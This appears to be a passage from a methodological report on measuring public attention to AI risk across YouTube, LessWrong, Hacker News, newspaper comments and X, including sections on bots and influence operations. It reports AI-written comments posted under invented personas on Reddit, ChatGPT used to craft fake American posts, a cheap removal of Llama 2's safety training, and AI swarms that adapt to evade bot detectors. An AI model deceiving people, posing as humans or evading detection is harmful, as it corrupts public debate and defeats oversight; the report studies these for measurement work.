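| Video | Published | Total on 1 October 2026 | Total on 1 November 2026 | Views in October |
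|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | March 2023 | 1,000,000 | 1,150,000 | 150,000 |
| Debate | June 2025 | 400,000 | 405,000 | 5,000 |
| Explainer | 5 October 2026 | none | 90,000 | 90,000 |

Grouping the November totals by publication date would assign 90,000 views to October 2026 and 1.15 million to March 2023. But people watched the videos 245,000 times in October, and more than half of those views were of the oldest one. Grouping by publication date usually makes recent months look quiet, because new videos have had less time to collect views. Searches have the opposite bias, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

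Saving totals takes few requests, since each can cover up to 50 videos. A monthly gain can occasionally be negative, because YouTube may freeze or change a count while checking it. YouTube also discards what Google's *How engagement metrics are counted* calls low-quality playbacks, such as one person streaming a video in several windows. In June 2026, Google clarified that developers may keep some statistics for more than 30 days if it has accepted their use of the data, so anyone planning a series of several years should get that acceptance before starting.

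### Two changes to the definition of a view

Until 31 March 2025, YouTube counted a view of a Short (its brief vertical format) only after the video had played for a certain number of seconds. Since then, it has counted every start or replay, and Google applied the change to the API's figures as well. If a Short starts 1,000 times a day but plays long enough to meet the old rule only 600 times, the change would raise its daily views from 600 to 1,000, although nobody watched any more than before.

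YouTube extended the rule to all videos on 24 August 2026. When a video starts automatically on the home page, it now counts as a view even if the person scrolls straight past. McNeal (2026), in *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch*, gives the old minimum for longer videos as 30 seconds, but YouTube (2026) describes the old measure, now called an "engaged view", as clicking to watch or watching past the initial seconds. If YouTube's description is right, most of the extra views come from autoplayed videos that people immediately skip, so the videos YouTube promotes most will gain the most views.

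Creators can still see engaged views in their own statistics, but the public count uses the new definition. The total for a long video from 2025 therefore mixes views counted under the old and new definitions. Separating Shorts from other videos would at least limit the 2025 break to one series, but the API doesn't mark which videos are Shorts. Length is only a rough guide, since Shorts can last up to three minutes and other videos can be that short too.

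The second change is especially awkward for a series on AI risk because it came about two weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread on X. If views of AI-risk videos on YouTube doubled between August and September, the monthly totals alone couldn't show how much of the increase came from Coxon and how much from the new definition. A researcher could compare the totals with views of videos on unrelated subjects, or check whether comments rose too. Dent (2026) reported in November, in *YouTube will start boosting public view counts*, that another change, involving viewing on televisions, would soon raise the totals again.

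### Estimating the size of YouTube

YouTube's API provides no monthly total of uploads to use as a denominator, but researchers can estimate one by trying random video addresses. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) sampled the whole site by generating random versions of the 11-character code in each video's address. In *How big is YouTube?*, team member Ethan Zuckerman compares the method to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use. The team estimated that YouTube had 13.3 billion videos, more than 4 billion of them posted in 2023.

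Trying complete codes is slow, so the team now searches for only the start of a code. YouTube's search engine treats the part of a code before a hyphen as a separate word, so a search for a few random characters can find every video whose code begins with those characters and a hyphen. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method gives results similar to the slower one and takes only a few hours.

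The sample is no use for finding AI-risk videos. If people had posted 20,000 of them in 2023 (an invented figure), they would have made up one in 200,000 of that year's uploads, and a random sample of 100,000 videos would probably contain none. To estimate the share of uploads that are about AI risk, researchers have to divide a count from searches or channels by an estimate of all uploads, so any videos missing from the count are also missing from the share.

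Most uploads also have almost no audience. According to the website TubeStats, a video with 150 views ranks above about two-thirds of all videos, and one with a few thousand is in the top tenth. Counting only videos with more than 1,000 views, both on AI risk and overall, would exclude millions of family clips from the comparison. Comparing videos within one format would also help, because Shorts now make up over 90 percent of new uploads, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia that IBC reports.

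Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) gives Omdia's total as 29 billion at the end of 2025. The earlier figure of 13.3 billion comes from a different organisation and perhaps a different method, so measuring growth by subtracting one from the other would be risky. Sampling regularly with one method is better, but YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to companies that scrape the site to train AI models.

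### Views and watch time

A view counts the same whether someone watches for a few seconds or an hour. If a million people watch a 40-second Short to the end, they spend about 670,000 minutes on it. If 50,000 people each watch 30 minutes of a 90-minute interview, they spend 1.5 million minutes on it, more than twice as much time from a twentieth as many views.

For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Chen and Abramovitch, 2025), Marcus Abramovitch used the API to collect the views and length of every video on selected channels. The aim was to compare how much attention each channel attracted for its money. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that supports such videos, and Abramovitch helps to distribute its grants. The basic measure is

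viewer minutes = views × video length × average share watched

Outsiders can find a video's view count and length, but they usually have to guess the average share watched or ask the creator. For a 27-minute film about AI with 507,000 views, the total is about 4.6 million viewer minutes if the average viewer watched a third of it, but 2.7 million if the average was a fifth. One creator complained that the estimate for their TikTok videos was wrong by a factor of ten.

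The 2026 definition of a view makes this guess more likely to mislead, because people who scroll past a video add views but almost no minutes, which lowers the average share watched. If the film's view count had risen by half under the new definition and a researcher still assumed that viewers watched a third of the film on average, the estimate would reach 6.8 million minutes with no extra viewing.

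Chen and Abramovitch then multiply viewer minutes by three weights, for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment (roughly, how well the message fits the cause). Because the weights multiply, modest differences in judgement compound. A 30 percent discount on each leaves 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, which roughly cancels a threefold lead in viewing time. If each weight could be half or twice its proper value, the result could be anywhere between one-eighth and eight times the correct figure.

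Some of the weights also rest on thin evidence. To explain the high rating for Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, Abramovitch said he had asked about 50 people questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was. Their answers reflect Miles's reputation among those people, which may differ from what ordinary viewers learn. Another group that makes AI videos estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

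Rational Animations, which makes animated films, ranked eighth in viewer minutes per dollar with or without the weights, mainly because it spent more than all the other channels combined. Viewer minutes per dollar is a reasonable way to rank grants but a poor way to rank channels by attention, since an expensive channel can have a large audience. Unweighted viewer minutes are better for tracking attention over time. Constant weights wouldn't change the trend for any one channel, but they would change the combined trend whenever viewers moved between channels with different weights.

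### Long videos, short videos and TikTok

The difference in length also affects how researchers classify videos. In a study of language models in health, Zhou and colleagues analysed 3,559 YouTube videos and 3,272 TikTok videos. The median transcript had 3,228 words on YouTube and 228 on TikTok. If researchers count every video that mentions risk, a typical YouTube video has about 14 times as many words in which a mention could appear. They would also count a two-hour interview with one remark about extinction the same as a film devoted to the subject, unless they recorded how much of each video dealt with it.

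YouTube and TikTok videos were more positive about these uses of AI than news sites, research press releases or Reddit. TikTok videos were also less likely to discuss risks than news articles and press releases, with YouTube in between. Some of that gap may be because a one-minute video leaves little time to discuss risks. The risks were mostly unreliable health information rather than catastrophe.

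The study covered December 2022 to December 2024, but an error in TikTok's research API, which approved researchers use to collect data, stopped TikTok data collection from 18 August 2024. TikTok had not fixed the error by the time the paper was revised. YouTube supplied more videos in total, but TikTok supplied more per month covered, about 160 compared with about 145. A chart combining all the sources would show a fall in late summer 2024 caused by the missing TikTok data.

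TikTok's research API has other faults. Zheng and colleagues cite one audit in which more than 55 percent of the videos the API returned as a random sample were from Saturdays, and another in which its view counts differed from those on the site. Their random sampling method doesn't use the research API. TikTok's video IDs include the second each video was posted, so researchers could in principle draw equal samples from every month, but collecting a large enough sample takes months.

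## Specialist forums and newspaper comment sections

Three specialist forums still let anyone count old posts for free. LessWrong covers rationality and AI, and was founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum is for discussion of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Hacker News is where people interested in technology share and discuss links.

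LessWrong, the EA Forum and Hacker News date their posts and keep old ones public. LessWrong's API returns each post's votes and number of comments. Brooks collected all EA Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. *Hacker News Multi-Term Histogram* (Willison, 2025) provides a tool that charts how many Hacker News stories match a search term each month. Researchers can use these forums to track discussion continuously from before 2023, when Twitter and Reddit ended free access, to after it.

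### Counting by tag

LessWrong and the EA Forum also label posts by subject, so researchers can count them without choosing search terms. They have to choose a tag instead, and the choice makes an enormous difference. These totals come from LessWrong's tag index in August 2026 and cover the forum's whole history:

| LessWrong tag | Posts |
|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 |
| AI Risk | 1,572 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 |
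| Existential risk | 619 |
| Superintelligence | 204 |
| AI Safety | 99 |

The "AI" tag is the most dependable of these because it is one of a few core tags. According to *The Core Tags* (Ruby, 2020), moderators decide for every post which core tags apply. But Ruby's list has "AI Alignment" where the 2026 index has "AI", so the tag may have become broader.

In 2021, no core tag covered more than 30 percent of LessWrong's posts. From about April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT's release, AI posts multiplied while the number on most other subjects stayed level. These figures exclude posts with negative scores, and raising the minimum score makes AI's share larger.

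Narrower tags appear on older posts only if someone goes back to add them. This applies to the more than 20 tags that one LessWrong user created, including "Deceptive Alignment". *Propose and vote on potential tags* explains that EA Forum users can create tags themselves. They can also vote on how well a tag fits a post. The average EA Forum post had 1.6 topics in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. An increase of that size would more than double the total across all tags even if the number of posts stayed the same.

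### Abstract and tangible risks on LessWrong

The most detailed study of AI-risk posts on LessWrong covers the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 901 posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" and analysed 884 of them. They first read 20 posts and comments closely, then six more posts, and found two ways of writing about risk. In posts about *abstract* risk, writers reason about future systems, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity to make paperclips. In posts about *tangible* risk, writers use evidence from existing systems and worry that people will misuse them, for instance to write malware or build bombs. One such post reported that undoing the safety training of the model Llama 2 had cost less than $200.

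To sort all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. Software turned the posts and sentences into embeddings and measured how similar each post was to each sentence. Every post received two scores, one for each kind of risk:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32 examples

The researchers assigned each post to the category with the higher score. Because many posts mixed the two, they also subtracted the abstract score from the tangible score to show how far each post leaned towards tangible risk.

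In a test on 40 posts that three people had labelled, the classifier matched the agreed label 85 percent of the time. Pairs of labellers agreed with each other 80.1 percent of the time. With only 40 posts, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 percent.

Tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent of the total in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5 percent in the year after. The researchers put more trust in a stricter test, which measured how far posts leaned towards tangible risk and dropped those with low scores, leaving 55 percent of the data. On that test, the average lean rose by 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random post from after the release would lean further towards tangible risk than a random earlier post about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nothing had changed. By the usual convention,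 in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, this is a small-to-medium effect, though the researchers call it medium to large.

The shift after GPT-4's release in March 2023 was 0.29 standard deviations, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the highest-scoring posts. Every post written after GPT-4's release was also written after ChatGPT's, so the shift is not separate evidence of a trend.

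The classifier may have exaggerated the change. One of the example sentences for tangible risk was about users getting ChatGPT to produce harmful content. Nobody could have written about ChatGPT before its release, so later posts could match that sentence more closely just by naming the product.

The number of abstract posts may have risen even though their share fell, so the falling share doesn't mean that people lost interest in superintelligence. The published test result implies that one year had roughly 280 posts and the other roughly 600. If the second year had more, as the growth in AI posts suggests, abstract posts rose from about 200 to about 365. Tangible posts can also be about catastrophic risk, such as warnings that a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic.

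The researchers also concluded that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk instead of forming two camps. They report that 94 percent of authors had posts in both categories when low-scoring posts were included, and 2.3 percent when only the clearest cases were. The 94 percent can't describe all authors under the two-way split, because at most about 350 posts counted as tangible, so no more than about 80 percent of the roughly 450 authors could have written one. The figure may count a single post in both categories if it scored high enough on each. That would still support the weaker conclusion that most posts mix the two kinds of risk, which the people who labelled the posts also found.

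Anyone extending this study to 2026 should check the tags first. Unless LessWrong has since reorganised its tags, nearly all of the 901 posts probably came from "AI Risk", because the August 2026 index lists only eight posts under "AI Alignment". If so, more than half of the posts ever tagged "AI Risk" date from those two years, even though the forum has published many AI posts since. Posters may have switched to narrower tags such as "AI Control", which has 771 posts.

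### AI in Hacker News titles

Hacker News has no subject tags, so researchers count words in titles. beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, counted submissions with the separate word "AI" in the title. They first exceeded 1 percent of a month's submissions in October 2016, 5 percent in February 2023 and 10 percent in May 2025, and peaked at 15.9 percent in February 2026. A wider list adds terms such as "LLM" and the names of models and companies:

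| Share of Hacker News titles | 2025 | 2026, to August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" only | 10.9% | 14.4% | +32% |
| Wider list | 16.1% | 21.9% | +36% |

The wider list finds about half as many titles again, but both lists show growth of about a third.

The rise in "Show HN" posts, in which users present their own projects, accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points of the growth in AI's overall share. These posts went from 3.2 percent of submissions in late 2022 to 13.4 percent, but they mention AI only modestly more often than other submissions do (19.8 percent of Show HN titles in 2026, compared with about 13.6 percent of the rest).

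Voting makes AI more prominent on Hacker News than its share of submissions suggests. lcamtuf (2026), in *How much of HN is AI?*, checked the top five stories for each day of February 2026 and found AI news among them on all but three days. If the top five had been drawn at random from submissions, 21.9 percent of which were about AI, about eight days would have had no AI news.

Counts of AI titles also include product launches and programming tips, so they can't show how much people discuss risk. Measures of tone are a slightly better guide. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that 27 percent of top Hacker News posts about AI were negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. As on Reddit, though, a negative post may not express worry about risk.

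The choice between top posts and all submissions can also affect when a rise seems to begin. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* summarises an analysis of 24,910 top posts since 2019, in which AI posts rose sharply only after GPT-4's release in March 2023. AI had passed 5 percent of all submissions the month before.

### New members, votes and machine-written posts

LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, so the number of published posts depends partly on their decisions. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon estimated in 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts, apparently written by AI, about discovering some kind of awakening in a chatbot. By a colleague's figures, the average was closer to eight a day, up from less than one.

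Even eight machine-written posts a day would come to about 240 a month. Over the two years covered by the study of abstract and tangible risk, LessWrong published fewer than 40 posts a month under the tags the researchers used. If moderators had let the machine-written posts through and their authors had tagged them "AI Risk", the monthly count could have been several times higher.

Some people may have submitted these posts because chatbots advised them to. A reader who replied to Raemon asked several chatbots where to publish this kind of writing, and every one suggested LessWrong. By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakenings and more reports of plausible-looking machine learning experiments, which were harder to judge.

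LessWrong's first policy on AI-written text, introduced in March 2025, barred first-time authors from using any. In 2026, the site announced that all authors must put text that AI has written or substantially edited in labelled blocks. The moderators admitted that they had enforced the old rules very unevenly on established users. They extended automatic rejection to those users and lowered the detector score that triggers it. A fall in posts after the change could therefore come from stricter filtering. LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects, so researchers can count them separately.

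The EA Forum allows AI-written posts but labels them. Its first policy relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that they had barely changed. Since 3 July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) has used a detector called Pangram to mark posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators expect to miss some posts that contain a little AI writing, and they don't apply the policy to older posts. Anyone excluding AI-written posts from a series should therefore run the same detector on the whole archive.

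Vote scores on LessWrong need similar care, because members with more karma (points earned from other users' votes) cast stronger votes. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, has 700 points in a copy of LessWrong's archive, but far fewer than 700 people may have voted for it. As long-standing members gain karma, scores can rise even if the number of voters stays the same.

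### Comments in the New York Times

Newspaper comment sections include people who would not join a forum about AI. In 2026, a LessWrong user asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to sort reader comments on two New York Times pieces. One was about OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was a guest essay by Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

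For the essay, Claude sorted 199 comments with at least two upvotes into 29 themes, assigning each comment to only one. The comments had 4,372 upvotes in total. The table shows seven of the themes.

| Theme in comments on Soares's essay | Comments | Upvotes | Upvotes per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed will keep the AI race going | 8 | 547 | 68 |
| Soares is right, and AI should slow down or pause | 12 | 456 | 38 |
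| Private labs are reckless and lack oversight | 3 | 263 | 88 |
| Serious alarm about extinction or loss of control | 11 | 246 | 22 |
| AI isn't an agent, and talk of doom misleads | 16 | 200 | 13 |
| The alarm is marketing | 8 | 152 | 19 |
| The threat is overblown | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The ranking of themes depends on whether one counts comments or upvotes. The most common theme in comments, that AI isn't an agent and talk of doom is misleading, ranked only ninth by upvotes. That theme and the view that the alarm is marketing together made up 12 percent of comments and 8 percent of upvotes.

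Sorting comments by upvotes shows which ones appealed to voters, but not how many people held each view, since one reader can upvote many comments and early comments have longer to collect votes. A single well-written comment can also make a whole theme look more popular, as may have happened with the three comments about reckless labs.

Claude's choice of themes matters just as much. The theme of serious alarm about extinction or loss of control drew 6 percent of the upvotes. Merging it with the first three themes in the table, whose comments mostly treat the danger as real, would raise the share to 35 percent. Many comments probably fit several themes, and another model, or Claude on a second attempt, might have sorted them differently.

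The user concluded that existential risk had become a respectable subject, at least among the newspaper's left-leaning readers. The comments on the Hugging Face story are better evidence for this than those on Soares's essay, which was about extinction and so naturally prompted comments about it. The Hugging Face article didn't focus on extinction, yet alarm about it was the most upvoted theme in the comments.

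*An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*, a 2023 LessWrong post, looked informally at a few comments on a column by Ezra Klein. The most recommended comment compared AI to a daughter who had begun to beat her parent at every game. The second dismissed AI risk, and the third expressed general anxiety about technology. Readers may have become more worried since then, but the post's methods differ too much from these results, which use a model's labels for 199 comments in 2026, to establish a trend. Measuring a trend would require applying the same labels to comments on every AI article over time and reporting the number of articles, since editors decide what readers can comment on.

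### What insiders can show about the public

LessWrong's members are very different from the general public. Of the 558 people who answered its 2023 survey, 89 percent were male at birth and more than half worked in computing, and their median age was 29. Members were also discussing extinction from AI years before most people had heard of the idea, so the amount of discussion there could stay level while public concern grew rapidly.

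Discussion of AI can rise among insiders before it rises elsewhere. AI posts surged on LessWrong in April 2022 but didn't pass 5 percent of submissions on Hacker News until February 2023. But this is one case, and both groups may have been reacting to advances in AI at different speeds, so it gives no basis for predicting when, or whether, the next surge on LessWrong will spread to the public.

Forum posts can also reach the public through a few journalists and authors. Klein's column quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and linked to LessWrong, according to *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*. One link in a national newspaper may introduce an argument to more people than hundreds of forum posts, but it doesn't add to the forum's post count. Forum archives are therefore better for tracing when an argument first appeared and who developed it than for estimating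 how many people have heard it.

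## Bots, bought engagement and brigading

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, which nobody could do on X, Reddit or YouTube. Counts from the large platforms therefore include some activity that has little to do with how many people care about AI risk. An *inauthentic account* misrepresents who is behind it, whether a person or software runs it. *Brigading* is organised voting, commenting or reporting by people sent to a discussion from outside it. People can also buy likes and views from commercial sellers, or pay genuine influencers to cover a subject. These practices inflate different figures:

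| Practice | Figures it mainly inflates | Figures it may barely change |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Posts and distinct authors | Views and likes by real people |
| Bought likes, views and followers | Engagement and apparent reach | Posts and authors |
| Brigading | Votes and comments in the targeted discussions | Posts across the whole site |
| Paid influencers | Views and likes by real people | Posts and authors |

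Whether to exclude this activity depends on what is being measured. Bought likes aren't evidence about the public. But if a charity pays a popular YouTuber to explain extinction risk and a million people watch, those people have still heard about it. The video therefore belongs in an estimate of how many people the subject reached, but not in a count of YouTubers who chose the subject unprompted.

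### The Chinese accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted material that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". The posts said that AI was straining the electricity grid and raising bills, and cartoons showed data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. These posts count as AI-risk posts under the broad definition because they describe a harm from AI, but they are not about catastrophic risk.

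In June, OpenAI had described what looks like the same operation in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and asked for short English comments written as if by ordinary Americans. They also requested comic strips about the price of electricity capacity. Likely inauthentic accounts posted these strips on X beside links to genuine news stories. The users also had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how to keep accounts running without detection. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

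Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that the illustrations X published as examples also appear in OpenAI's report. The two companies hold different records, so their agreement strengthens the case that the posts came from China, although X may have started from OpenAI's findings. The evidence that the posts influenced anyone is much weaker, and OpenAI found no sign that they spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts.

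Stan (2026), in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, describes how Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, tried to find the accounts. X had not named any of them, so Linvill took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and said that no real people had seen their posts about data centres. The lack of engagement doesn't quite establish that, since people can see a post without reacting to it.

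According to a summary in Stan's article, most of the accounts also had no engagement, but the 59 accounts Linvill found are less than a third of the 200. Linvill searched for only one hashtag, while OpenAI listed three as examples, so the search may have missed accounts that used only the others. It probably also missed some posts by the 59 accounts. According to Linvill's spreadsheet, each account posted two or three times before X suspended it, which would make 118 to 177 posts, more than the 90 found. Linvill's check is good evidence that part of the operation failed. It's unlikely that the rest succeeded, but the check doesn't rule it out.

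Opposition to data centres also grew after the posts that Linvill found. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. A few dozen accounts that posted in January and had no visible audience are unlikely to have caused that rise. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that the issue is probably not a Chinese invention, since the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agree on it.

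Some politicians and commentators claimed much more than X had. The Daily Wire cited unnamed experts as saying that bots were prompting states such as Maine to ban new data centres. Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, told a business conference in August that China was spreading a lot of negative propaganda about the subject, according to Alabama Daily News. Neither claim is evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, giving it far more reach than the posts Linvill found.

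Sharing a news outlet's article doesn't prove that an account is connected to the outlet. Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that fake accounts had shared a story from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, whose owner, David Higgins II, denied any relationship with them. A researcher who removed every post linking to the story would also remove posts by local residents.

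### What outsiders could once check

X did not release the accounts' posts. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists what this leaves unknown, including how much engagement the 200 accounts received, what the other 199,800 were doing, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or part of a much larger spam operation that also covered other subjects. DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024. She supports removing the accounts, but argues that people without a stake in data centres should be able to examine the accounts. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centres for their AI businesses.

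Twitter used to share such data with outside researchers. On 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company, it gave them the posts of six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. The networks had written 705,864 tweets aimed at the US midterm elections. Of these, 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes, but the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. Only the full data would show whether any of the 200 accounts had a similar success.

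DiResta also warns against judging impact from likes alone, because accounts in a network often like and repost each other's posts. For example, 50 likes from fake accounts increase a post's measured engagement without adding any real readers.

### What 200 accounts can add

The accounts that Linvill found posted only two or three times each, so 200 such accounts would add 400 to 600 posts. A busier network could badly distort a post count. Suppose 200 accounts each post five times a day for 30 days, and each post gets two views and no reactions. They would add 200 × 5 × 30 = 30,000 posts. The figures for this busier network, like the others in this table, are invented.

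| Measure of AI-risk posts | Without the network | With the network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 40,000 | +300% |
| Distinct authors | 6,000 | 6,200 | +3% |
| Total views | 40 million | 40.06 million | +0.15% |
| Median views per post | 200 | 2 | −99% |
| Likes and replies | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |

The number of posts quadruples, but almost nobody sees the new ones. Median views per post also fall sharply, which could give the false impression that genuine posts had lost their readers. Counting each account at most once a month would reduce the network's contribution from 30,000 to 200.

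Counting distinct authors protects only against a small number of accounts that post often. If all of the 200,000 accounts that X reported had posted about AI risk once, the number of distinct authors in the example would rise from 6,000 to 206,000. Counting only authors whose posts reached a minimum number of views would remove most of these accounts, but it would also remove real people with few readers.

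Fake accounts can also gain some views by replying to popular posts, whose readers may scroll down to the replies. Clemson's *Digital Yard Signs* describes a network on X that only posted replies. Its accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, but a typical post received several dozen views. At 40 views each, the 30,000 posts in the example would add 1.2 million views, or 3 percent of the total instead of 0.15 percent.

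### How detection works

One way to detect automated accounts is to score each account separately. A model trained on accounts that people have labelled calculates the score from features such as the account's age, its followers, how fast it posts and whether it ever stops posting overnight. Researchers treat accounts that score above a chosen threshold as automated.

A high bot score doesn't necessarily mean that an account is deceptive, since some automated accounts, such as one that posts new AI papers, openly describe themselves as bots. A person paid to pose as an American mother may get a low score, because the account is inauthentic but not automated.

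Another approach is to look for signs of coordination between accounts, such as identical wording, the same links in the same order, or repeated posting at the same time. Suppose two unconnected accounts each post five times a day at random moments. With 1,440 minutes in a day, they would post in the same minute about 25/1,440 = 0.017 times a day, or once every two months. If two accounts with that posting rate did so 20 times in a month, it would be very unlikely to be chance.

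Real people can also post at the same time or in the same words, though. Two strangers who follow the same news may both react within a minute of an announcement, and supporters of a petition may all paste the same suggested text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell malicious coordination from genuine grassroots campaigning, which also tends to come in bursts.

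Investigators therefore combine several signals. While examining a second Chinese operation, OpenAI noticed that accounts from two groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted it appeared inauthentic, had been created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they are fairly persuasive.

A detector that does well in a test can still wrongly flag many people. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American defence contractor Two Six Technologies, reports an average precision of 86 percent and recall of 83 percent for models that identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X. Assuming half of the accounts in the test were inauthentic, these figures mean that the models wrongly flagged about 13.5 percent of the genuine ones.

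In the example with 6,000 genuine authors and 200 fake ones, a detector with those error rates would catch 166 fake accounts and wrongly flag about 810 genuine ones, which would make up more than four-fifths of the flagged accounts. Removing every flagged account would leave 5,224 authors, turning a 3 percent overcount into an undercount of about 13 percent.

The errors could also make a real surge look smaller. Newcomers often have new accounts, few followers and little posting history, which can make them look suspicious. If an alarming news story brought thousands of them into the discussion, a filter might remove more real people that month than in any other. Publishing the series with and without the filter would show how much the filter changes it.

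A detector built to find one kind of account can miss others. Two Six Technologies looked for lasting accounts that at least sometimes openly supported Russia or China. It excluded accounts that were created to spread a single message or that posted only about another country's politics, so it probably would have missed accounts that posted two or three times about American electricity prices. This may help explain why it found only 5,000 to 11,000 active inauthentic accounts for each country, far fewer than the 200,000 in X's announcement.

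The loss of free data has made all of this harder. Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts, can now show only scores based on data collected before mid-2023. Studying coordination costs even more than studying individual accounts, because researchers need posts from many accounts, including innocent ones for comparison. Linvill could check X's claim only because Clemson had kept data from accounts that X had since suspended.

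Companies also share less with one another. DiResta cites a report that by early 2024 X had largely stopped working with other platforms to track influence networks. Her team found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as inauthentic, including 81 linked to China. Nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data centre posts and X's announcement.

### Language models and AI swarms

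Language models weaken the clues that both kinds of detection rely on. Older networks could often be detected because they posted the same sentence from many accounts. A language model can phrase the same opinion in hundreds of ways, so comparing the wording of posts reveals less.

In an experiment that began in late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts claimed invented personal experiences. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. A researcher counting authors in that community would have counted all of these accounts as people.

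Schroeder and colleagues warn of a more capable system, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Unlike a conventional bot network, which follows a fixed script, a swarm could join existing communities, learn their slang and stay for months.

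A bot swarm would be especially damaging to counts of AI-risk posts over time because it could inflate posts, authors, replies and likes together, so counting authors separately would offer little protection. The bots could also post gradually, which would make the increase look like a trend instead of a suspicious spike.

Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms and governments respond. They also give a reason not to overestimate the effect of fake accounts. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. However, human operators limited how fast that operation could adapt, and AI could remove that limit.

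The contractor's findings from X suggest that Russian and Chinese operators had not yet moved to swarms on a large scale. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of posts from their accounts fell by half, and the number of accounts did not grow much. The operators used AI mainly to improve pictures and probably for translation. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went silent for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would.

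Most of these accounts still had hardly any audience. A typical one received a single engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year, which had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. But these findings cover only accounts that the company's models could recognise, so a swarm that successfully imitated ordinary users would be missing from the data.

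Fear of bots also causes measurement errors. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people can discredit real users by calling them bots. If many users got a platform to remove someone's worried posts about AI by reporting them as spam, the count of worried posts would fall even though the concern was genuine.

### Bought likes and views

Researchers can test bought engagement directly by buying some for their own posts and seeing how much of it the platforms remove. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has done this repeatedly since 2019. The latest results are in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026).

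Between September and November 2025, the team published 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts it had created and bought engagement for them from commercial sellers. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 inauthentic accounts. The team reports paying €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item, but it gives the same total for a separate test of advertisements, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

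The team checked after four weeks how much of the engagement remained, and after five weeks how many of the accounts the platforms had removed:

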